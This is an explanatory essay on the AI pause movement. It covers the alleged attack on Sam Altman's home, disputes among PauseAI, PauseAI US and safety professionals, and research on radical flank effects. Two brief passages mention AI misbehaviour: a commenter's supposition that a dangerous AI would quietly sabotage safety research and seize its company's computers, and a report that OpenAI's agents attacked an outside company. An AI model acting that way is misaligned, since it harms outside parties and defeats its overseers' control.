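Before dawn on 10 April 2026, an incendiary device set fire to a gate at Altman's house. Within an hour or so, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he had struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

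The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and carried a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. The criminal complaint, quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), says he also wrote about "our impending extinction". If the complaint is accurate, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive.

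The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for attempting to destroy property with explosives and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm. State prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, arson and other charges, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). The second alleged target was a security guard. A conviction on the state charges could bring a sentence of 19 years to life, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*.

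The main dispute is over his intent. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and accused prosecutors of overcharging a vulnerable young man to please a billionaire. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, answered that she would have done the same for any San Franciscan. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone, and that they had been trying to get him treatment for recent mental health problems.

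Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment in place of prosecution (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Its outcome is unclear.

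Police have also considered whether he had help. According to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### What the groups say about Moreno-Gama

Kirchner had led Stop AI, so its new leaders could only say that he no longer belonged to it. In April 2026 they said they had removed both founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, for "provocative statements regarding violence." The alleged threat to OpenAI involved only Kirchner, and Reichstadter's known protests have been nonviolent.

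Moreno-Gama's connections were much looser. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to the statement, none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous, and he had held no role and attended no events. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could also refer to peaceful campaigning, such as organizing a petition.

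After the attack, PauseAI banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group routinely does with banned users. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised investigators might need the messages. This was sensible, because missing messages would have made the group's account harder to believe.

Stop AI says that Moreno-Gama joined its online forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group told him that it would, and he stopped posting. He was more open with the hosts of a podcast about AI, Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. He talked with them about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

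Most of this account comes from groups with a strong interest in seeming unconnected to him, but investigators could check it, and nobody has produced evidence that he did more than post. Some commentators called him a "PauseAI activist", a label that would then apply to anyone who joins an open chat.

The two forums' rules kept violent talk out, but they may also have kept moderators from learning more about him. Asking whether he could discuss violence was not a threat, so police would have had little to act on. A moderator could still have asked him privately what he meant. A volunteer might not have been able to help someone in acute psychosis, but a single warning or a flat "yes" was unlikely to help him.

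### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose, can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric". She thinks people who insist extinction is imminent should expect someone to act on it, and that the lockdown was a warning they ignored. She does not accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky or Holly Elmore of calling for violence. She cited a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", as an example of raising the stakes.

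A writer in City Journal described how this might work in Kirchner's case. A disaffected young man already preoccupied with violence would find a moral reason for it in the movement's ideas, and his friends would look away. The writer credited Stop AI with not looking away.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks critics too easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want regulation or a pause. He advises governments and companies to engage with those seeking regulation or a pause. In his account, the Luddites of 19th-century England objected to how machinery was disrupting their lives, and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thinks ignoring people today could drive a few of them to violence too, but that it would be wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of campaign groups.

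PauseAI makes a similar argument about itself, saying that without organised movements, people who are afraid would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The two cases give this argument mixed support. Kirchner had helped to found a nonviolent group, but neither his colleagues nor his own promises restrained him. Moreno-Gama apparently never went beyond the open forums, so his case is a poor test of whether real membership would have helped. Any benefit is hard to see because the people a group does restrain never appear in the news.

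Weiss-Blatt could be right that rhetoric contributed to the attacks even if almost everyone who hears it remains harmless. If ten million people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and one in five million of them attempted violence because of it, there would be two attackers. Two cases can't show whether the true rate is higher than this or zero, particularly when one defendant's lawyer says he was psychotic and might have fixated on something else.

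People have also turned to violence over AI without any apparent fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "no data centers". Weiss-Blatt's case would be much stronger if researchers found that threats against AI companies mentioned extinction far more often than other complaints, after allowing for how many people hold each view.

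It is also unclear what she wants people to stop saying. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Dario Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 25%, so a rule against frightening people would silence executives along with protesters. A narrower rule might do more good. Saying that AI could kill everyone describes a danger, while calling particular employees murderers and saying that only days or months remain comes closer to telling listeners whom to stop and how soon. Speakers can describe the danger without such language, and can explain why violence would not reduce it.

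### Why violence would defeat the cause

An attack on one AI executive or office would leave the other companies running and the chips and published research intact. A frightened company would probably share less with outsiders, and its safety staff would have reason to avoid the protesters who hope to persuade them. People sometimes taunt pause advocates by saying that they would be bombing laboratories if they really believed in extinction, but this assumes that bombing would help.

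The damage would spread to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Huge numbers of environmentalists have campaigned peacefully, yet a few arsons and tree-spikings (driving metal into trunks to endanger loggers) were enough to popularise the word "ecoterrorist". The movement against AI is far smaller and newer, so a few attacks could define it more completely.

Violence would also give governments a reason to treat campaigners as a security problem. The US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the April attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reported the statement without that condition. Peaceful campaigners also want to change public policy, and some politicians would not distinguish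 them carefully from violent ones.

Attacks could be especially damaging to a pause treaty, because its inspectors would need to enter data centres and talk to staff, and governments that feared attacks would want to hide both. If security agencies took control of AI policy, the public would see less of it, and American and Chinese officials would find it harder to trust each other with information.

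Critics can quote Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to bomb illegal data centres, which complicates the movement's position. His defenders answer that he wanted governments to enforce an international agreement, as police enforce laws, and that private citizens have no such authority. The distinction is sound, but an agitated reader may miss it and remember only the proposed airstrike.

These arguments are mostly about consequences, so someone sure that a particular attack would succeed might reject them all. PauseAI and Stop AI therefore also rule out violence absolutely. PauseAI says everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones".

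### Condemnation and blame

Both groups condemned violence after the lockdown and again after the attack. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, responded on the day of the attack. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Some people online, though, called the attack "justified".

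Neither group announced major new rules. PauseAI already barred lawbreaking, moderated its server and vetted volunteers. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said it would "double down" on peaceful and lawful work. Stop AI already counted property damage as violence. Its leaders now stressed that their commitment to nonviolence covered statements as well as actions, which would exclude the kind of statements they accused the founders of making.

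Insiders had feared this kind of association before either event. In September 2025, Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters", Transformer reported. He was thinking of protesters who looked foolish, but the news two months later was of an alleged death threat.

Elmore flew to Washington for PauseAI US's demonstration at the Capitol and its meetings with Congress, and landed to find reporters asking about the attack. She felt "really smeared". PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators were using the attack to make the whole safety movement look extremist.

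Altman was more generous than some of those commentators, writing that anxiety about AI was "justified" and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Within a week of the attack, Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly defended critics' right to speak and objected to lumping them all together as "doomers". He softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks and seeing that Lehane had acknowledged people had legitimate questions.

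Fournes worried that such attacks would discredit a peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, thought the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people condemned its fringe. The attack did not visibly reduce protest turnout. Stop the AI Race drew about twice as many marchers in San Francisco in July as in March. But marchers already cared about the issue, so their turnout doesn't show whether the April news made congressional staff less willing to talk to campaigners.

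## Why do many safety professionals keep their distance from pause activists?

Safety professionals who kept their distance from pause activists mostly disagreed with the demand for a pause, doubted PauseAI's accuracy, worried about their reputation or access, or disliked how some activists treated them. They were avoiding the activists long before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home. In 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why so many people who wanted to slow AI down would not publicly support PauseAI. The student thought that they should support it or, if a pause was much more popular than PauseAI, that someone should fix that.

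### Disagreement with the demand

Some people in the thread did not want a pause. One expected that if private companies stopped, military laboratories would lead the field within about three years, and no treaty could stop them because governments keep such work secret. Another commenter would have been overjoyed to see AI research go underground, since small groups that can't publish can't build on each other's discoveries.

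Others opposed a careful company or the United States stopping alone, though they might accept a coordinated slowdown. One of them thought PauseAI was asking companies to stop alone. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore wrote in June 2025 that PauseAI doesn't advocate unilateral pauses, although she doubted they would be as bad as critics think. Some professionals may therefore be avoiding the group because of a demand it doesn't make.

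One commenter spent less than an hour building a rough numerical model comparing racing with slowing down. As a critic summarised it, racing would raise the chance that the United States "wins" from 70% to 75%, but cut the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. If a good future needs both, racing lowers its chance from 35% to about 19%, consistent with the commenter's conclusion that racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. The critic replied that a country that stopped indefinitely on its own would surely have less than a 70% chance of winning. That is true, but if the chance of solving alignment stayed at 50%, stopping would still be better than racing unless the chance of winning fell below about 38%. The two disagreed mainly about inputs that neither could measure.

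Another commenter thought PauseAI was counting on a frightening accident to rally the public in time. The commenter expected a dangerous AI to start by quietly sabotaging safety research and taking over its company's computers, so the public would see nothing alarming. The events of summer 2026 are some evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company and politicians noticed, though an AI that hid successfully would not have made the news.

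Several people thought a pause would never happen. One compared its advocates to Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese soldier who kept fighting in the Philippines for decades because he refused to believe the war was over. That comparison looks much weaker since January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and answered "I think so", according to Shapira in *Special Report*. No government has agreed to a pause, but a safety researcher who endorses a coordinated one is no longer more radical than the head of a leading lab.

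### Accuracy, reputation and manners

Critics disputed proposals on PauseAI's website. The group wanted developers to obtain approval for training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, but a commenter pointed out that an individual could train a model that small. PauseAI also wanted to ban models that developers expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unless the developers could guarantee safety. By 2025 many models had passed that score without causing harm. A defender thought PauseAI had probably not updated the page, but a legislator's aide reading it would not know that.

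The critics make mistakes too. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* accused the group of copying the climate movement without a scientific consensus behind it, and mentioned blockading an AI company's office. Stop AI held the blockades, and PauseAI forbids them. Another critic claimed that PauseAI's protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil, but after someone checked the video, he conceded that he might have misremembered. He had also quoted them chanting that Amodei and Hassabis were reckless.

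The reason insiders give most readily is worry about access to politicians, and some of that worry is reasonable. One person in the thread admitted to a less flattering feeling. They support PauseAI US and have defended it publicly, but feel silly doing so because street protests don't bring the status that technical research and long policy reports do. They suspected that many others felt the same. Someone who stays away out of embarrassment may sincerely describe it as concern for the movement's credibility, since the two feel much alike.

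Other people had unpleasant dealings with activists, and most of them named Holly Elmore. One said she tended to accuse him unfairly of conspiring with AI companies, and guessed that he could be much more enthusiastic about a different organisation with similar goals. Someone else who works on AI safety complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery when they argued about a conference he had attended.

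PauseAI could quickly address some of these reasons by correcting a web page or apologising for an insult, but it would have to give up its purpose to satisfy someone who opposes a pause.

### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued more generally in *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025) that working as a moderate keeps a person's beliefs more accurate. He contrasted moderates like himself, who try to get companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, with radicals, who campaign for drastic restrictions.

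Moderates have to persuade well-informed people. If Shlegeris tells a company's engineers something false about how they monitor their models, they will correct him, and if he does it often, they will stop listening. Campaigners mostly address the public or politicians, who seldom know enough to object, so their mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Shlegeris added that radicals have little reason to learn details such as how office politics affects each company's safety work, and that they often imagine the companies as "faceless bogeymen".

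A former machine learning engineer who volunteers for PauseAI replied that this didn't match his experience. The group had recently campaigned about specific voluntary testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and had considered how the staff would feel. But he conceded that, as an activist, he struggled to have two-way conversations with people at the labs. Another reader called the description of radicals a strawman. A third asked Shlegeris to imagine someone who donates to PauseAI and attends its milder protests, but still wants Anthropic's defenders to consider them well informed. This person, the reader suggested, would keep some of the advantage.

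Insiders also have reasons to think well of the companies. They may want a job there or fear losing access, and many of their friends already work there. In a reply to Elmore in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone. The former employee thought money, status and peer pressure strongly affected even people who believed themselves unaffected.

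The two arguments concern different kinds of mistake. A lab's engineers will quickly tell a moderate that a monitoring scheme would make the model too slow to use. They are much less likely to tell him that the company shouldn't exist, and he may stop getting invited if he begins to think so. Plenty of people will ask a campaigner at a high street stall why anyone allows AI development, but nobody there will notice that her figure for a training threshold is out of date.

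Past predictions offer a rough way to compare the two groups. In the 2023 dispute over scaling policies, Simeon Campos, an outsider, predicted what would happen to the companies' promises more accurately than Anthropic's Evan Hubinger did. But that is one case, and Campos was a specialist in AI standards rather than a street campaigner. A better comparison would be to have moderates and radicals forecast many decisions, such as which companies will delay a release in the next year, and count how often each group was right.

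### The charge of complicity

Elmore thinks insiders keep their distance because of what they would lose. She belonged to the effective altruism movement and spent years trying to persuade its members. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told them they should be ashamed of their "complicity" and that she would now focus on "the moral majority who wants to protect the world". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she called them the hardest people to convince, because they had invested the most in believing that companies such as Anthropic build AI reluctantly.

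Elmore also condemns people by name. When Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, her one-word comment was "Sellout," according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. The following summer she explained to Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

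Her main reason is that she and Anthropic's safety staff want different things. In her view, they are trying to reach a world with superintelligence safely, without asking who will control it or whether everyone else agreed to go there. She compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and asked why anyone worried about it wouldn't stop the train first. She also suspects that many people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope, at some level, that their company wins.

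According to a critic who had read one of Elmore's posts on callouts, her word for criticising people publicly by name, her other reasons were that there is an emergency, that people easily ignore polite criticism, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that callouts bring in donations and recruits. The critic didn't find these reasons decisive, and thought abrasive condemnation had not worked very well in animal advocacy, where Elmore used to work.

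Liron Shapira, who interviewed Elmore and volunteers for PauseAI US, defends about half of what she does. He thinks that if AI is likely to kill everyone soon, a person who knowingly helps to build it is doing wrong, and that saying so is a reasoned judgement. But Elmore also called Amanda Askell of Anthropic egocentric, a claim that would need evidence about Askell rather than about AI. Shapira told Elmore that she sometimes makes such claims without showing her reasons, and he reports that she didn't object to the description.

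One of her admirers disagreed, and thought it could be reasonable to work for an AI company almost exclusively on safety, or after making a detailed public commitment about how to use one's influence there. That standard would let critics distinguish between a company's employees, while the label "sellout" covers both a safety researcher and the head of a training team.

Activists also accuse safety professionals of timidity, a milder charge. In the 2025 thread, someone defended safety advocates for asking American politicians only for basic reporting and transparency, because the request was hard to argue against and still valuable. Another commenter answered that if a whole field had settled on one modest request, it had failed badly at widening the range of policies that politicians would consider. Elmore responded to timidity by talking about courage, and in August 2026 she published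 a post called *You can't have courage for someone else*.

### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name, a demand and a commitment to lawful protest, but they have separate leaders, which many outsiders didn't know. Da Rui and Fournes noted in one line of their appeal for PauseAI that the American group was distinct. One reader objected, under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that whatever one group did would affect how the public saw the other. Another wanted a fuller account, before anyone gave money, of how the two groups had developed together.

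Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote to supporters that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* describes him as a former machine learning engineer who had run the French branch. One recipient posted the email on LessWrong the same day because it was confusing for volunteers.

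Fournes explained that, on principle, PauseAI would point out harmful actions but not attack people's character. "We do not make humans the problem," he wrote. "The problem is their actions." He connected this with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence and argued that nobody wins people over by vilifying them. He also thought the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and he wanted to make that easy. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes much the same approach.

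He quoted almost nothing Elmore had said. This spared her a public list of offences, but it left readers arguing about the principle without knowing which remarks had broken it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Elmore had criticised that summer, thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to leave. He said that in its position he would have been "frantic to sever ties" and would probably have changed the organisation's name to do it, though he was not endorsing every reason in the email.

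Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought PauseAI's reasons were bad enough to cast doubt on its other thinking. In 2023, while he still worked at OpenAI, he had used *Richard Ngo's Shortform* to praise the safety movement's focus on technical alignment. He later called it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge each other's character in order to cooperate. He considered this one of the mistakes through which the AI safety movement had become ideologically captured.

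Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also thought much less of PauseAI after reading the email. He had hoped it would do better than the American group. Fournes wanted to bring people "to the table", which puzzled Habryka if it meant the labs. He thought lab staff should have one vote each on the future, like everybody else. Another commenter guessed that Fournes had meant persuading people rather than negotiating with chief executives.

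Ngo is right that a campaign can't entirely avoid judging character. PauseAI wants governments to stop relying on company promises, and the case for that depends partly on whether the people who made them can be trusted. The rule is also hard to apply in borderline cases.

| Statement | Source | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Anthropic's own policy | An action that anyone can check |
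| Hassabis is "reckless" | Chant at a pause protest | His decisions, or perhaps the man |
| Carlsmith is a "sellout" | Elmore | His motive |
| Askell is egocentric | Elmore | Her character |

One commenter proposed that organisations limit themselves to the first kind of statement and leave the rest to individuals, because when an organisation condemns someone, many people repeat the condemnation without knowing the person. PauseAI could have defended this rule more easily than its own. The rule wouldn't have helped with Elmore, because she always speaks for PauseAI US and, according to another commenter, sees her criticisms as representing the organisation.

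Another reader thought an unfair accusation is wrong because it is false. If an activist kept exaggerating the danger of today's AI, people would tell her to be accurate, not that she had violated a policy on nonviolence. By that standard, PauseAI should have listed the accusations it thought were false.

Even without that principle, there is a case for separating the groups. One person wrote that they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach, and her hostility made them uncomfortable. They said they knew others who felt similarly. A group that loses volunteers over another group's remarks has good reason to say publicly that the remarks aren't its own.

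### "Nuremberg trials"

The longest argument under the email was about prosecuting people who work at AI companies. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagined that a disaster had shown the world how dangerous AI was, asked what would happen to those responsible, and suggested "the Berkeley trials, perhaps". Her imaginary defendants protest that building superintelligence broke no law, and she answers that the defendants at Nuremberg also said they had broken no law. The title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. Elmore's version presumably gives AI staff a reason to worry now about a possible future trial.

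A critic in the thread considered this a call for indirect violence by the state, since she had included safety researchers. The critic also thought it would make cooperation impossible, because a researcher inside a company might publish a paper that PauseAI could show to politicians as a reason to stop, but wouldn't do so to help people who planned to put them on trial.

Habryka was astonished. He argued that societies use trials instead of violence, and he absolutely supported trials for AI company staff. He thought the average person would expect the law to punish anyone who built a machine that might kill everybody. He considered reckless endangerment already a crime, and thought the attack on Hugging Face was a strong enough case to hold OpenAI criminally liable under existing law.

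Others objected that "Nuremberg" means something more specific. The judges there convicted people of crimes that nobody had defined when they acted. One commenter mentioned the propagandist Julius Streicher, whom the judges sentenced to death for crimes against humanity. The US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment. Habryka replied several times that he didn't want retroactive laws, and eventually said he would have phrased the demand as prosecution under existing statutes plus new laws for the future.

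By then he was defending something milder than Elmore's post. She had raised the objection about missing laws herself and answered it with the Nuremberg precedent, which only helps if a court may punish acts that were legal at the time. New laws avoid this problem. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, would apply to people who kept building superintelligence after the bill passed.

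Threatening people for what they have already done could also backfire. Strategists since Sun Tzu have advised leaving an enemy a way out, because people who expect no mercy fight hardest. An engineer who expects a trial whatever happens has a reason to prevent a pause. One commenter therefore suggested an amnesty for nearly all AI work done before 4 September 2026, with strict enforcement of new laws afterwards. Elmore didn't take up the idea. In October she again made her case to Shapira for jailing AI developers, and he agreed with her more than before.

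### What funders would pay for

Habryka attributed PauseAI's rule to its trouble with funders rather than to ethics. He wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of grants for work on extinction risk, had stopped funding all advocacy. According to him, it had also blocked anything resembling calls for violence, a category so broad that it included "jokes in which a fictional character advocates for violence". He said PauseAI had more or less been told that it couldn't get money for that reason, and guessed that the experience had made its leaders paranoid about upsetting people. He partly blamed the funders, but also thought PauseAI US had caused much of their anger.

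Some of this fits other evidence. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA* that the fund had given PauseAI US several smaller "speculation grants" and then nothing in its main round that year, which surprised her. But a fund can turn down an applicant for many reasons, and the smaller grants show that some of its money had reached an advocacy group, so this does not establish that the fund adopted a general ban. Habryka is guessing about what PauseAI's leaders were thinking.

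PauseAI also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which gave it enough in 2025 to advertise four paid jobs, as PauseAI announced in *A new phase for PauseAI*. The institute has condemned Anthropic by name, so it could not consistently object to all harsh criticism.

Small sums matter to these groups. In 2026 PauseAI UK had money only until the end of June, and a reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether it really had a month left to raise £25,000. If a funder's lawyer dislikes a joke, a group that small may drop the joke, and perhaps the campaign it belonged to. The resulting politeness isn't necessarily a sign that activists have come to agree with insiders. Funders could publish the conditions they set, so that applicants don't have to learn them from rumours.

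### Did anyone change?

Calls for restraint have not visibly changed Elmore's approach. Shapira had urged her to show more of her reasoning, and PauseAI had disowned her by early September. In October she returned to Shapira's podcast to criticise Yudkowsky, partly over a photograph he had posed for. She thought it embarrassed the cause and made it harder for her to work on AI safety in public. Safety professionals say much the same about her. She has also rejected calls for the groups to get along, in a post whose title refers to the rival Judean factions in a Monty Python film.

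Elmore can work with people who disagree with her, however. On 5 September she published a friendly conversation with Gary Marcus, who wanted to pause OpenAI but wasn't ready to pause AI as a whole.

Elmore's callouts haven't obviously worked on their targets either. Carlsmith was still at Anthropic the summer after she called him a sellout. Criticism had a small effect on Sébastien Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind who had posted a picture of somebody pointing a rifle at a figure in a Pause AI hat. After Shapira and others objected, Krier made his account private but didn't delete the post. Activists' tone may keep some safety professionals away, but some people at the companies are no more polite.

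Personal contact seems to have done more than scolding to bring the two camps closer. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a writer who attended the campaigners' conference describes finding the group's strategy more reasonable, and closer to the writer's own views, than expected. Anyone who goes to such a conference is already somewhat open to persuasion, but attending still corrected the writer's mistaken impression.

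PauseAI did change, by cutting its ties with PauseAI US. Leicht had warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that movements tend to splinter when they change their goals, but this one splintered while both halves kept the same goal and went on doing similar things. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Fournes urged people to drop everything, contact journalists and policymakers, and join protests. About four days after the resignation, PauseAI US was taking its own volunteers to meet congressional staff.

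Elmore told Shapira that congressional staff were far more receptive than before and wanted details. This suggests her reputation had not shut PauseAI US out of Congress, though she was describing her own group's success. She had moved from San Francisco to Washington that year to be nearer to elected officials, and no longer put much effort into persuading company staff. Her manner does her less harm there than it would do PauseAI, which still hopes to win over insiders.

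Shapira had a similar experience when he joined a volunteer's calls with senior congressional staff. Before Coxon's resignation, someone told them, "we're not doing the treaty". A couple of weeks later, staff were asking how much money Congress should give the government's AI safety institute. The volunteers replied that Britain already spent 85 million and that America should spend more.

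## Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

A movement's radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. The congressional staff who wouldn't discuss a treaty with PauseAI US's volunteers were soon asking them how much money the government's AI safety institute needed. The treaty may have made the funding seem like a small request, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in between may also explain the change. Incrementalists who avoid the protesters are betting that the effect is negative, while protesters who say they make room for modest laws are betting that it is positive.

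### Contrast and association

Suppose a senator's aide reads that protesters have chained an AI company's doors shut, then gets an email from a small nonprofit that wants companies to publish their safety plans. She might compare the two groups and find the nonprofit more reasonable than she did last week. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Or she might decide that both groups panic about AI and think less of the nonprofit because of a protest it had no part in, which is guilt by association.

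Her reaction depends partly on whether she sees two groups or one. She could also have both reactions, and a survey would measure only the difference between them.

| | If contrast is stronger | If association is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | People who dislike the radicals warm to the moderates | People who dislike the radicals turn against the moderates too |
| Funding | Donors who have begun to worry give to the group they can defend | Donors leave to protect their own names |
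| Access | Officials and companies meet the moderates and refuse the radicals | Officials and companies refuse both |

Funding and access don't have to follow public opinion. A foundation might fund moderates because it fears what the radicals will do if nobody else makes progress, even if its opinion of the moderates hasn't improved. A company might let in outside testers for the same reason.

Radicals can also help by getting people to talk about an issue. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that when this happens "all boats rise", but that violence can bring a whole movement down. The British public disliked Insulate Britain for blocking major roads, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much bigger issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes.

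### Civil rights donations

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in the 1980s while studying who funded the American civil rights movement. He examined donations to seven major organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), though the title of his 1984 article gives 1957 as the starting year. Mary Nell Morgan explained in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), a review of his later book, that he looked at "exogenous income", or money from outside supporters such as churches, labour unions, foundations and companies.

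According to Social Change Lab, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as more radical ones gained strength, which suggests that black radicals had not frightened those donors away. He extended the argument in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, claiming that the radicals had furthered many of the moderates' goals.

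Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a radical group. This may surprise people who think of King as a moderate, but a group is radical only relative to the others around it at the time.

Haines measured donations, which are better evidence than poll answers. But the donations have other possible explanations. Television showed police attacking peaceful marchers in those years, and that could have led people to donate even if there had been no radicals. Radical groups also sometimes turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already winning attention and support, which would make it look as if the radicals had caused the moderates' success.

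### Experiments

Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide who reads about which protest. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans before collecting the data. Participants read about movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion, some of which had blocked highways or vandalised property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. The dilemma is that the actions most likely to attract attention also put people off.

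That research was about the protesters' own movement. Two of the same researchers then worked with Brent Simpson to study what happens to a separate, moderate group in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately, so some people read about a group that wanted drastic change but protested politely, and others about a group that made modest demands but damaged property.

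In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the more extreme activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The table shows how people rated the second group, on a 7-point scale for animal rights and a 100-point scale for climate.

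| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights: after moderate tactics | Animal rights: after radical tactics | Climate: after moderate tactics | Climate: after radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| How much people identified with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

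Every rating moved in the direction that contrast predicts, but the gains were small. In each experiment, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. The radicals lost more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. The researchers found no change in people's views on the wider cause, and Republicans reacted much as Democrats did.

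People who read about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year supported the moderate group about as much as people who read about a group with a 15-year plan. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists more by what they do than by what they ask for.

This matters for PauseAI US, which tells donors that demanding a treaty makes moderate safety measures easier to pass. Its demand is radical but its methods are lawful, and in these experiments that combination did not help the moderate group. The experiments don't refute the claim, because participants rated organisations, not laws. Demanding a treaty could make an audit requirement look modest even if it didn't improve the reputation of the people proposing the audits. But a flank effect of the kind Simpson's team found would have to come from Stop AI.

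The design also favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and weren't told that the groups were allies. The experiments always included two groups, so they can't show how the moderates would have fared if people had read only about them.

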